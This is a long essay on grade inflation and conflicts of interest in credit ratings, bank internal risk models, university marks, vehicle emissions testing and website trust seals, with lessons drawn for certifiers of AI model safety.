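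In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the claim that Fitch's growth inflated company ratings. Fitch's success varied between industries for reasons that may also have affected ratings. If, for example, Fitch did best in industries whose companies had unusually stable earnings, ratings there would be high with or without Fitch, and a researcher who did not measure that stability could mistake it for an effect of competition. Once Bae, Kang and Wang corrected for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. This undercuts the main evidence for inflated company ratings but does not affect the CDO evidence, which compares how two agencies treated the same deal.

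A new agency can also compete by being stricter. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, studied S&P's entry into rating insurance companies, a business that A.M. Best had dominated. S&P demanded higher standards for a similar grade, and the insurers that sought its rating were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. These insurers had a reason to seek a second rating because each A.M. Best grade covered a range of quality. For example, if A.M. Best gives an A to insurers scoring from 70 to 90, an insurer that scores 88 gets the same grade as one that scores 72, but it can set itself apart by getting an A from the stricter agency.

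This works only if buyers know that the two As differ and are willing to pay for the difference. Under a rule that accepts an A from any approved agency, the stronger insurer would have much less reason to pay for S&P's opinion.

A rating agency paid by investors has different incentives from one paid by issuers. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) examined how S&P's ratings of a company changed after Egan-Jones, a small agency that charges investors, began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to the company's credit risk, and investors learned more from its rating changes. Xia argues that S&P became more concerned about its reputation once investors could compare its ratings with a second opinion.

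Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so part of the improvement might have happened anyway. It may have picked companies just as investors began to worry about them, when S&P would also have been paying more attention. Even so, the result suggests that an investor-paid agency can be useful with a small market share. For AI, a small certifier funded by hospitals or insurers might make developer-paid certifiers more careful, if it could get enough access to form an opinion worth comparing with theirs.

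The Fitch and Egan-Jones studies are compatible, because the two agencies were competing for different customers. An issuer might get a better rating from S&P by threatening to hire Fitch instead, but it could not get a higher rating from Egan-Jones by offering its business. The number of agencies alone is therefore a poor guide to how competition will affect grades.

### Why company ratings held up better

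Agencies downgraded company bonds often, but usually not by much. Benmelech and Dlugosz measured downgrades in notches, or single steps on the rating scale. In 2002, when a weak economy led Moody's to downgrade 30 per cent of the company bonds it rated, the average cut was 1.8 notches. For bonds made from pools of loans, the average cut was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in the first nine months of 2008. Nearly a third of those 2008 downgrades were of tranches rated AAA, while very few AAA company bonds had lost that grade since 1984.

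One reason is that a bank can change the size of a CDO's tranches in an afternoon, while a company exists before anyone rates its bonds and can't easily rebuild itself to meet a grade boundary. CDO designers also had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could test a structure before applying and stop adjusting it as soon as it reached AAA. Many CDOs therefore had little protection beyond the minimum, and a small error in the agency's assumptions could make the grade wrong.

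The safety of a top tranche also depends on how many loans fail together, which matters much less when an agency rates one company. In the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, an average of about 70 per cent of the pool was tied to home loans, and another 19 per cent was other CDOs concentrated in housing. When house prices fell, one mistaken assumption undermined thousands of ratings at once. CDOs of this kind dated only from 1999, so the agencies had never seen how they performed in a housing crash. By contrast, the agencies had watched company bonds through many recessions, and outsiders could check a company's rating against its accounts and share price.

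Shopping also affected company ratings. Kronlund finds that new company bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to view the company favourably, especially when a bond had only one rating. Issuers often delayed a less favourable rating until after the sale. Bonds with upward-biased ratings defaulted more often, and the effects were strongest for bonds that were hard to rate, as Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts. In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) find no support for shopping in their tests and conclude that companies obtained an extra rating mainly because regulations made it valuable. Both studies can be right if companies shopped for some ratings and needed others to satisfy regulations.

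The comparison also makes company bonds look somewhat better than it should, because the shock of 2007 began in housing and reached CDOs first. Benmelech and Dlugosz's data end on 22 September 2008, a week after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, so they miss most of the damage to other companies. Ratings of bonds made from loans also still contained some information. Mandel found, in a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, that higher-rated mortgage bonds and CDOs defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. This supports the order in which agencies ranked the bonds, but investors who bought AAA bonds because the rating meant almost no risk had also relied on the level of risk being right.

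### What the records cannot separate

The records rarely show the ratings that an issuer saw and rejected. Eric Kolchinsky, who led a CDO team at Moody's, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse just one especially questionable deal. The banker replaced Moody's with another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. In a database, that deal would appear as one that two agencies rated AAA, with no sign that the issuer had shopped for ratings. A simple count of ratings therefore underestimates how often issuers shopped, by an unknown amount.

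Catering is just as hard to distinguish from sincere error. An analyst might raise the AAA share of a deal by ten percentage points to keep a client, or because he believed that house prices would not fall across the whole country. Both decisions leave the same adjustment in the file and the same downgrade later. The link between one agency's adjustments and its rival's assumptions makes sincere error a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but it doesn't show why an analyst made a particular adjustment. The experiments on auditors suggest that the analysts may not always have known their own motives.

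A published change of method raises the same problem. In 2006, S&P's new CDO model reduced the protection needed below a five-year AAA tranche from 4.7 to 3.2 per cent of the pool, according to a table in GlobalCapital's *S&P's New CDO Rating Model*. The old figure may have been too cautious, or S&P may have wanted more business. Default rates alone cannot show which, because thousands of these bonds went through the same crash, so their results are closer to one test of the new standard than to thousands.

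The effects of payment, competition and regulation are also hard to separate, because during the CDO boom the major agencies charged issuers, competed for the same deals and issued grades that regulators had written into their rules. Removing any one of these might have kept standards up, or it might have changed little. The 1974 switch isolates the effect of payment much better, but it involved ordinary company bonds and two agencies.

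Griffin and colleagues recommend that agencies publish their assumptions, data, methods, fees and any discretionary changes for every rating. An AI certifier could keep a similar dated file for each model, with the test results, the grade under the certifier's written rules, the grade it issued and its reasons for any difference. Auditors could then check whether departures from the rules favoured the certifier's largest clients.

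## Bank and credit data: grades built on models outsiders cannot check

Griffin and Tang measured S&P's adjustments against the output of S&P's own risk model. In banking, a model is a formula or program that turns data about a borrower or a market into an estimate of risk. If the model's output was wrong, S&P would have issued bad grades even if it had never adjusted anything. Bank supervisors call this danger model risk, which Kiefer and Mayock (2020) describe in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* as the harm that can come from decisions based on wrong or misused model results.

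Bank capital rules add a conflict of interest, because the supervised bank often builds the model. An AI developer that supplies its own test results to a certifier has much the same conflict.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the first international agreement, Basel I (1988), a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a shaky company as to a sound one, even though it could charge the shaky company more interest. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting banks with approved models estimate each borrower's chance of default within a year. A formula converts the estimate into a risk weight, the share of the loan that counts towards the capital requirement.

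Suppose a bank lends a large company €1 million and must hold capital equal to 8 per cent of the loan's risk-weighted amount. According to *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), a typical loan of this kind has a risk weight of about 90 per cent if its estimated default risk is 1.5 per cent. The bank then needs €72,000 of capital. If the bank estimates the risk at 0.8 per cent, the weight falls to about 75 per cent and the bank needs €60,000. The company will probably repay either way, so the outcome of one loan is almost no evidence of which estimate was right.

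Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied what German banks did with this freedom in *The limits of model-based regulation* (2021). Of 1,603 banks, only 45 applied to use their own models, but those 45 held about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years. During those years, two of these banks could lend to the same company while only one bank's capital requirement depended on its own model's estimate.

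For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than estimates that did not. At the median estimate, this difference cut the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The estimates were also lower than the default rates that followed. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76 per cent more than they had to hold.

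The shortfall appeared in every year to 2012, including the recovery, so honest banks' surprise at the 2009 recession does not fully explain it. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans in the approved portfolios than on their other loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was higher. Banks short of capital made lower risk estimates than other banks, even for the same borrower.

This need not have involved fraud or anyone going back to alter old numbers. A bank's estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new rules. The underestimates were worst among loans made after the reform. By 2010, the gap between actual and estimated default rates was about one percentage point wider for loans from the year after the reform than for loans from the year before. Behn and colleagues conclude that the new incentives made the models perform worse.

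### Different banks, same loan

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each has to estimate the same borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos compared these estimates for 14,870 loans and 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. The lowest bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median for the same loans, and the highest bank's averaged 69 per cent above it.

Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A fall of one percentage point in a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was associated with a fall of 0.07 points in its risk estimates relative to the other banks' estimates. The link was stronger for private companies, where less public information leaves banks more room for judgment. Low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged, so these banks probably left some of what they knew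 about their borrowers out of their reports.

These comparisons show which banks were more optimistic than their peers, but not which were right. Losses on traded assets provide a quicker check. Large banks report a "value at risk", often defined as the loss that their trading should exceed on only one day in 100. If the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days.

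*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted breaches at 16 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, using 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 breaches per bank per quarter, close to what it should have been, but it was 0.09 before the crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Taking bigger risks should not cause this, because a bank that does so should report a higher value at risk. Turbulent markets alone cannot explain it either, because the study controlled for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

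Regulators punish breaches. The capital requirement for trading is three times the value at risk for a bank with up to four breaches in the past year, rising to four times for a bank with ten or more. But a bank that is desperate for capital can lower its requirement now by understating its risk, and face a possible penalty later, when capital may be easier to raise. Banks that had just reached five breaches, where the multiplier starts to rise, had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below that threshold. Begley and colleagues argue that these banks had less to lose because they already faced extra scrutiny. Persistently bad models could account for some of the difference, though model quality is unlikely to change abruptly at five breaches. Fining AI certifiers for faults they missed would have a similar weakness if the fines came years after the certifiers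 were paid.

### A small error in correlation

Unbiased estimates of each borrower's default risk aren't enough to grade a pool of loans, because borrowers can default together. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows this with two bonds that each pay $1 and each have a 10 per cent chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche loses its dollar only if both do.

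If each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation between defaults is ρ, both default with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 0.1 and zero correlation, the senior tranche's risk is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. At a correlation of 0.1 it is 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09, or 1.9 per cent, and at 0.2 it is 2.8 per cent. An analyst who estimated each bond's risk exactly but assumed zero correlation when it was 0.1 would have missed nearly half of the senior tranche's risk.

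Coval and colleagues also simulated pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5 per cent chance of default over five years. The senior tranche of each pool bore only losses above 12 per cent. Its rating was AAA at a correlation of 0.2, in the A range at 0.4 and BB at 0.8. Investors would still have received nearly all their money. The grade fell so far because the top grades are very close together. All ten investment grades on the simulation's scale fit between annual default rates of 0.02 and 0.75 per cent.

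The errors grew when the middle tranches of 40 such pools were combined and divided into tranches again. A middle tranche of the new pool earned AAA at a correlation of 0.2 but only a grade in the B range at 0.4. Raising each bond's chance of default from 5 to 7.5 per cent lowered its grade from AAA to the BBB range. Many of the mortgage CDOs that failed were second-round pools like this.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI model with two safeguards that each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, one attack in 100 gets past both, but if they have a correlation of 0.1, almost twice as many do. A certifier that tests each safeguard separately and multiplies the miss rates assumes zero correlation, perhaps without realising it. Testing both safeguards together would give a better estimate.

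### Models that failed when behaviour changed

Lenders' behaviour can also make a once-accurate model wrong. Rajan, Seru and Vig studied US subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009 draft of an article published in 2015). They fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders still kept many of their loans. The model predicted too few defaults among loans made from 2001 onwards, and the error grew as lenders sold more of their loans to investors.

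A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure, but one that plans to sell the loan has much less, because investors pay according to what they can verify, such as the credit score. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006. The model rated borrowers with the same score alike in both periods, but in the later period lenders had not screened out those with insecure jobs.

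The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, where a lender's private enquiries would have mattered most. They were smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income. Falling house prices explained some of the error, but about half remained after Rajan and colleagues allowed for them and kept refitting the model to newer loans.

But loan sales cannot be the whole explanation. Kiefer and Mayock tested default models on US mortgages made between 2004 and 2016 and found that the models also failed after 2008, when the private market for pools of mortgages had almost disappeared. Both traditional and machine-learning models deteriorated. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in the economy, which altered the link between what a lender records when making a loan and what later pushes the borrower into default. Fitting the models to a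 mix of good and bad years generally made the traditional ones more stable but barely helped the machine-learning method.

An AI certifier faces both problems, since developers can adapt to its test and attackers can change their methods.

### How much certainty a grade can promise

*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (Pollanen, April 2026) argues that no model could have justified the AAA grades with the information available before the crisis. The failures described so far leave open whether a better model would have done so.

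The argument uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose an agency rates 10,000 sound tranches and 10,000 that will fail, and AAA means that only one in 10,000 fails. Even if the agency gives AAA to every sound tranche, it can give AAA to only one of the bad ones. A sound tranche must therefore be about 10,000 times as likely as a bad one to get the grade. In general, if a share π of candidates is sound and a share τ of those given the grade must be sound, this ratio must be τ/(1 − τ) × (1 − π)/π.

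| Share of candidates that are sound | Ratio needed if 99% of AAAs must hold | If 99.9% must hold | If 99.99% must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |
| 90% | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 101 |

Pollanen calculates that credit models of the quality found in published research reach ratios of roughly 50 to 300 at strict cut-offs, assuming their scores follow bell curves. At a ratio of 100, with half the candidates sound, about one AAA tranche in 100 would fail. AAA could still work for companies because nearly all those that seek it are sound, so a ratio of about 100 is enough (bottom row of the table).

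The paper does not prove that the agencies faced an impossible task. Pollanen assumes the limit of 100 as a benchmark instead of measuring it for CDOs. The 50 per cent figure comes from the crash, in which most of the AAA-rated CDO bonds of 2006 and 2007 were downgraded to junk. Before the crash, an agency could reasonably have thought that 90 per cent of candidates were sound. With a target of 99.9 per cent, it would have needed a ratio of 111, close to the assumed limit. Pollanen also counts a downgrade to junk as a failure, but bases the 99.9 per cent target on defaults, which are rarer. For today's pools of company loans, Pollanen assumes that only 40 per cent of candidates are sound, although none of the pools' AAA tranches has ever lost principal.

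Pollanen acknowledges that an agency could also have made the target easier to reach by requiring a thicker cushion below the AAA tranche. But it would then have issued fewer AAA ratings, and an agency paid by issuers had reason to avoid that. Removing this conflict of interest could have made agencies more willing to admit how little they knew, but it would not have given them better information.

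The same limit applies to AI certifiers. Suppose half of the models that developers submit have a serious hidden fault, and an audit passes 95 per cent of the sound models and 5 per cent of the faulty ones. One certified model in 20 will then be faulty, however the certifier is paid. If a grade of Excellent is supposed to mean that only one model in 1,000 is faulty, the certifier needs an audit that is much better at telling sound models from faulty ones, perhaps one that uses evidence from inside the model, or it should claim less for the grade.

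The number of tests also limits what a certifier can claim. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the certifier can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below about 0.3 per cent. To claim a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 300,000 attacks with no successes, and those attacks would have to resemble the ones real intruders will use.

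### Validation, benchmarks and floors

Supervisors had examined each of the German banks' models before approving it, and the banks had to compare its estimates with actual defaults every year and correct the model if the two did not match. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so supervisors had a great deal to check.

Validation can also fail because of the data. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their trading models on profit figures that included fees and commissions. Suppose a bank reports a value at risk of $10 million, then loses $11 million on its trades and earns $2 million in fees on the same day. The recorded loss is $9 million, so the day does not count as a breach.

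Supervisors have also had banks estimate the risk of the same set of real or invented loans, called a benchmark portfolio. This identifies banks whose estimates are far from the rest, but it can't show whether the typical estimate is right. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may start reporting what they expect other banks to report. In Germany, the underestimates were less pronounced for companies with a public credit rating, which hints that an outside opinion helps, though these companies made up only 0.1 per cent of the sample. A benchmark set for AI certifiers could include models with planted faults, so supervisors could compare each certifier's results with a known answer as well as with other certifiers' results.

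Capital floors limit how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. Basel III, the latest international agreement, lets banks use their own models but requires them to hold at least 72.5 per cent of the capital that the standard rules would require. If the standard rules require €100 million and the bank's models imply €50 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. The European Union began phasing in this floor in January 2025, starting at 50 per cent. In the United States, regulators proposed new capital requirements for banks of all sizes on 19 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary published by Columbia Law School.

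A floor works even if supervisors cannot tell whether a particular model is biased, but it also penalises a bank whose loans really are safer than the floor assumes. An AI certifier could apply the same idea by capping a model at Fair if its safety evidence came mainly from its developer. A developer with good results would then have to pay someone else to repeat the tests before its model could get a higher grade.

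## Records of school marks, vehicle inspections and website seals

Banks and rating agencies profit from favourable numbers, but grades also rise where nobody pays for them. Harvard College students pay the same fees whatever marks they get, yet A's rose from 24 per cent of all marks in 2005 to 60.2 per cent in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* by Claybaugh (2025), the dean of undergraduate education. AI grades might therefore still inflate even if developers stopped paying for them.

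Inflation does less harm if the grades still separate better products from worse ones. Suppose a certifier scores four AI models at 50, 60, 70 and 80, then becomes more generous and adds 15 points to each. The models stay in the same order, and a buyer who knows about the change can subtract 15. But if the scale stops at 80, the new scores are 65, 75, 80 and 80, and the buyer can no longer tell which of the top two models is better.

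### Why a school inflates its own marks

An employer who sees that a school gave many A's can't tell whether the students were good or the marking was easy. Chan, Li and Suen (2007), in *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*, show that this uncertainty can lead a school to inflate grades even if employers fully understand its motives. Nobody in their model pays for a mark. The school wants its graduates to earn well and cares most about the best ones, who may become its most generous donors.

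Suppose 60 of a school's 100 students are good in a strong year and 30 in a weak year, and one year in four is strong. A good student is worth $100,000 a year to an employer and a mediocre one $40,000. The school can give either 30 or 60 A's. If employers always trusted the marks, the school could give 60 A's in a weak year and raise the pay of 30 mediocre students by $60,000 each without lowering the pay of the good ones. But if it gave 60 A's every weak year, employers would cut the pay of A students to $77,500, and the school would do better to protect its good students by giving only 30.

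If the school gives a good student's pay three times the weight of a mediocre student's, it inflates grades in one weak year out of three. Employers who see 60 A's then pay each A student $85,000. In a weak year, inflating grades lowers the pay of each of the 30 good students by $15,000 and raises the pay of each of the 30 mediocre students by $45,000. The school values the loss and the gain equally because it gives the good students' pay three times the weight.

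Employers pay the right amount on average, but they can no longer tell which A students are good. The school also loses, because its good students earn $85,000 in strong years when they deserve $100,000. It would be better off if it could commit to honest marking. Inflation can spread, since employers find many A's at one school more believable when similar schools also give many.

Chan and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to auditors who want to please their clients. It could also apply to a certifier that takes no fees. A government institute that wanted its country's AI developers to succeed abroad would have much the same motive as the school.

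A column on the economics site VoxEU defends letting schools inflate marks. It argues that this freedom gives schools more reason to invest in teaching, and that employers can gain more from better-educated graduates than they lose from less informative marks. A safety certifier doesn't build the models it grades, so this defence would apply to safety certificates only if looser grades led developers to improve their models.

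### What Harvard's marks still showed

About half of the Harvard teachers that Claybaugh surveyed said they could not give the marks that students had earned. Departments compete for students, because high enrolments can bring new posts and guarantee teaching work for graduate students. Teachers also fear poor scores in student evaluations, which became compulsory in 2008, although Harvard's analysis found that marks only slightly predict those scores. This resembles catering because students, although they do not pay for marks, can take a different course.

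Some of the rise in marks could reflect better work. Students reported 6.30 hours of study outside class per course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. Most teachers still thought the marks were too high for the quality of the work. Having teachers re-mark old and new exam papers without knowing their dates would be a better test than study hours or teachers' impressions.

*A proposal for updating grading policies* (Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading, 2026) gives evidence of how much information the marks had lost. It ranks the 2025 graduating class by grade point average, where an A counts as 4.0, and again by average percentile rank, which measures where each student placed in each course. For example, in a course of 100 students who all get an A or an A−, an A− is at about the 40th percentile if 20 students get an A, and at about the 15th if 70 do.

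The two rankings had a correlation of about 94 per cent, so inflation had left most students in a similar order. Many students at the top had the same perfect grade point average, but percentile ranks could separate them because they took account of how common A's were in each class. Anyone with the marks of the whole class could therefore recover some information that had looked lost, but an employer with only one student's transcript could not. The correlation does not show that either ranking was right, since both come from the same teachers' marks.

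One law school dean told Harvard that its marks were "almost useless". Admissions deans said they had come to rely on standardised tests more than they would like. The share of US employers that screen applicants by grade point average fell from 73 per cent before the pandemic to 42 per cent. Employers can set their own skills tests instead, but few hospitals could test an AI model themselves.

### Limiting the top mark

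To curb grade inflation, Wellesley College, near Boston, set a limit in 2004 of 3.33, a B+, on the average mark in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. Science and economics departments already met this limit, so Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, could compare them with departments that had to mark more strictly.

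Average marks in the affected departments fell by 0.17 points relative to the others. Before the cap, 29 per cent of marks in the affected departments were straight A's, and the policy cut this by 14 percentage points. Most students who lost an A this way got some kind of B instead, and very low marks did not become more common. Marks fell by 0.30 to 0.33 points for students with the weakest test scores on entry, which suggests that generous marking had hidden real differences. Butcher and colleagues caution that the extra pressure over marks may also have hurt some groups' performance.

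After marking became stricter, enrolment in the capped courses fell by about 19 per cent relative to other departments, and the number of students majoring in these subjects fell by about 30 per cent. There was no such fall in enrolment in advanced courses, which had no cap, so a general loss of interest in the subjects is an unlikely explanation. Students also rated their teachers 0.11 points lower on a four-point scale. A certifier that tightened its standards while others did not could expect to lose clients in the same way.

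Cornell University began publishing the median mark for each course in 1996. According to research that Butcher and colleagues cite, this sped up grade inflation because more students chose the lenient courses. Publishing each AI certifier's average grade would help hospitals interpret a rating of Good, but it would also show developers which certifiers give that rating most easily.

Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to limit A's to 20 per cent of a class plus four, according to its announcement *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. That allows 24 A's in a class of 100 and six in a class of ten. The cap starts in autumn 2027 and should reduce A's to about a third of letter marks. A second vote replaced grade points with percentile ranks for deciding honours. A− marks have no limit, so marks could bunch up again at that level.

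The share of A's had already fallen to 53.4 per cent in autumn 2025 with no cap in force, Fox News reported. The student newspaper credited Claybaugh's report with the drop. The subcommittee doubts that persuasion alone can have a lasting effect, because teachers who mark strictly lose students to those who don't. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) describes arts courses responding to the prospect of a cap by replacing "vibes-based" grading with more concrete measures, or considering dropping letter marks.

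A cap suits a mark meant to identify the best students, but it would be a poor rule for safety certificates. If certifiers could give Excellent to only one model in five, they would have to deny it to the other four even in a year when all the models were safe, and they could still give it to one in five when none were.

Making marks coarser also has drawbacks. In 2014, Wellesley moved first-semester students to pass/fail, while teachers kept recording letter marks privately. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana found in *Making the (Letter) Grade* that the recorded marks fell by 0.13 points. This is consistent with theories of grade boundaries, which predict that students work less when a bare pass is enough.

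### A higher score that still carries the news

Online review scores also rise, even though reviewers usually have no client to please. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, argue that buyers feel pressure to leave above-average ratings because a low one would hurt the seller. Each generous rating raises the average, which makes an ordinary rating look harsher, and ratings become less useful over time.

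Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, test whether higher scores contain less information, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games on Steam, an online game store. In October 2019, Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. Chen and colleagues compare reviews by players just short of three hours with reviews by players just past it, before and after this change. Once the prompts began, players just past three hours wrote more than four times as many reviews as those just short of it, and the gap between the two groups in the share of positive reviews grew by 6.6 percentage points.

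To see whether the scores still fell when a game got worse, they compared the scores with reviews from players' first two hours, which the prompt did not affect.

| Before the prompt → after it | Just under three hours | Just over three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a monthly change in early reviews that also appeared in this score | 0.81 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.18 |
| Downturns in early reviews that moved a label with fixed boundaries | 47% → 41% | 42% → 12% |

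The label for prompted reviews had almost stopped responding, but much of the reason was arithmetic. If complaints double, a game with 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones falls 16 points from its score of 70 per cent, while a game with 95 positive reviews and 5 negative ones falls only 4.5 points. A label that responds only to a ten-point fall will not change for the second game, even though its complaints have also doubled.

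Chen and colleagues found little loss when they measured how closely the two sets of reviews moved together, regardless of the size of the movements. Each prompted review was less informative, but there were many more of them. The correlation fell by 0.03 more just past three hours than just before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance, but a moderate loss is also possible. Early reviews are also an imperfect benchmark, because they barely changed in response to faults that developers later admitted. The overall score did respond to those faults, falling by 2.9 points after the prompt began, compared with 1.0 before.

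Resetting the label's boundaries would make it respond to more downturns but also produce more false alarms. None of the alternative rules Chen and colleagues tried outperformed the existing label at the same false-alarm rate.

AI safety scores also cluster near the top of the scale. If a model goes from blocking 98 per cent of attacks to blocking 96 per cent, twice as many get through. A certificate that reports the failure rate shows this as a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, which is much harder to overlook.

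### Garages that drivers choose

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and lets drivers choose among licensed private garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each extra competitor added less leniency than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth.

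Bennett and colleagues consider it very unlikely that better-maintained cars in busy areas explain the pattern, partly because of how the tests work. For cars built before 1996, a mechanic measures the exhaust and can cheat by making a temporary adjustment or testing a cleaner car instead. Newer cars have a computer that records faults, which makes cheating harder. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which differences in maintenance alone would not explain.

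New garages were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by becoming lenient. Garages were less likely to become lenient if their customers were less likely to leave. Both results suggest that garages were trying to win or keep business. If new AI certifiers behave the same way, the first years of the market may be the most dangerous.

Garages had a reason to pass cars that should have failed, even though the state fixed the price of a test. A garage could not charge more for a pass, but a satisfied customer might bring in thousands of dollars a year in servicing and repairs.

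The graded party chooses the grader in both schools and garages, but pays the grader only in garages. The choice may matter more than the fee, although schools and garages differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. Earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently pass between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should fail. Inflation loses more information in garages than in schools, because a dirty car that passes gets the same certificate as a clean one and no later adjustment for generous marking can tell them apart.

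### Seals that attract the wrong websites

A certificate can even be a bad sign. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained among complex commercial sites, so simple sites, which have neither seals nor much opportunity to cheat, do not fully explain it.

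Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, which occurs when the people most eager for an offer are those it suits least. A dubious shop gains much more from a seal than a well-known one that customers already trust. If the issuer checks very little, the dubious shop has no reason not to apply.

Suppose 10 per cent of 900 trustworthy sites and 30 per cent of 100 untrustworthy ones apply for a seal. An issuer that accepts every applicant will give seals to 90 trustworthy sites and 30 untrustworthy ones. A quarter of the sites with seals will be untrustworthy, compared with 8 per cent of those without. The issuer would have to reject two-thirds of the untrustworthy applicants to make sites with seals as safe as those without.

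In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, the certifier measures quality perfectly, so weak sellers know they would fail and don't apply. A cheap AI certificate based on the developer's own answers would not deter weak applicants in this way. It might appeal most to unknown developers whose models would fail a proper test.

Issuers can check narrow claims more easily than general trustworthiness. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes revocable certificates for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as buying goods online. The certificates would cover specific facts, such as which tools an agent can use or what data it collects. The paper compares this to web browsers warning users when a site's connection is not encrypted. A browser can check the encryption on every visit, but a fraudulent shop can also encrypt its connection.

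## Before-and-after studies of the rating-agency reforms

After 2008, legislators who wanted stricter credit ratings tried to change what agencies could gain or lose by being lenient, but left the rating standards to the agencies. Most of the US changes came in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, and the European Union passed its own rules between 2009 and 2013.

The effects of the rating-agency reforms are hard to measure. Dodd-Frank covered every registered agency at once, so researchers have no unaffected agency for comparison, and it came just after a severe recession that would have changed ratings anyway.

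### Taking ratings out of the rules

A fund that may hold only highly rated bonds needs the ratings even if it distrusts the rating agency. Section 939A of Dodd-Frank therefore required federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations and use other standards of creditworthiness. In 2012 bank regulators stopped relying on ratings, which they had done since 1936, and banks must now judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can pay. In 2013 the SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for securities firms, which had used them since 1975.

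Dodd-Frank probably reduced companies' demand for a third credit rating. When S&P and Moody's put a bond on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, many rules used the lower rating unless a third agency, usually Fitch, broke the tie. *The Game Changer* reports that after Dodd-Frank, companies near the line became less likely to seek a third rating, and that a third rating affected their borrowing costs much less. A related paper, *The impact of the Dodd Frank act on the informational content*, finds that demand for Fitch's ratings fell most among companies whose other ratings differed. Both results fit the view of Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann that companies bought the extra rating mainly for its regulatory value.

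Section 939A cannot be the whole explanation because it does not bind the states, which regulate insurers. Insurers are among the largest holders of company bonds, and under the rules for insurers a third rating could still break a tie.

### Making agencies easier to sue

Accountants who let a company print their audit opinion in a prospectus can be liable if the opinion is misleading. Rating agencies had an exemption from this liability until section 939G removed it. They responded by refusing to let issuers print their ratings. SEC rules required prospectuses for many asset-backed bonds to include the ratings, so public sales of those bonds stalled within days. SEC staff promised not to enforce the requirement, at first for six months and then indefinitely. Issuers left the ratings out, so the new liability almost never applied.

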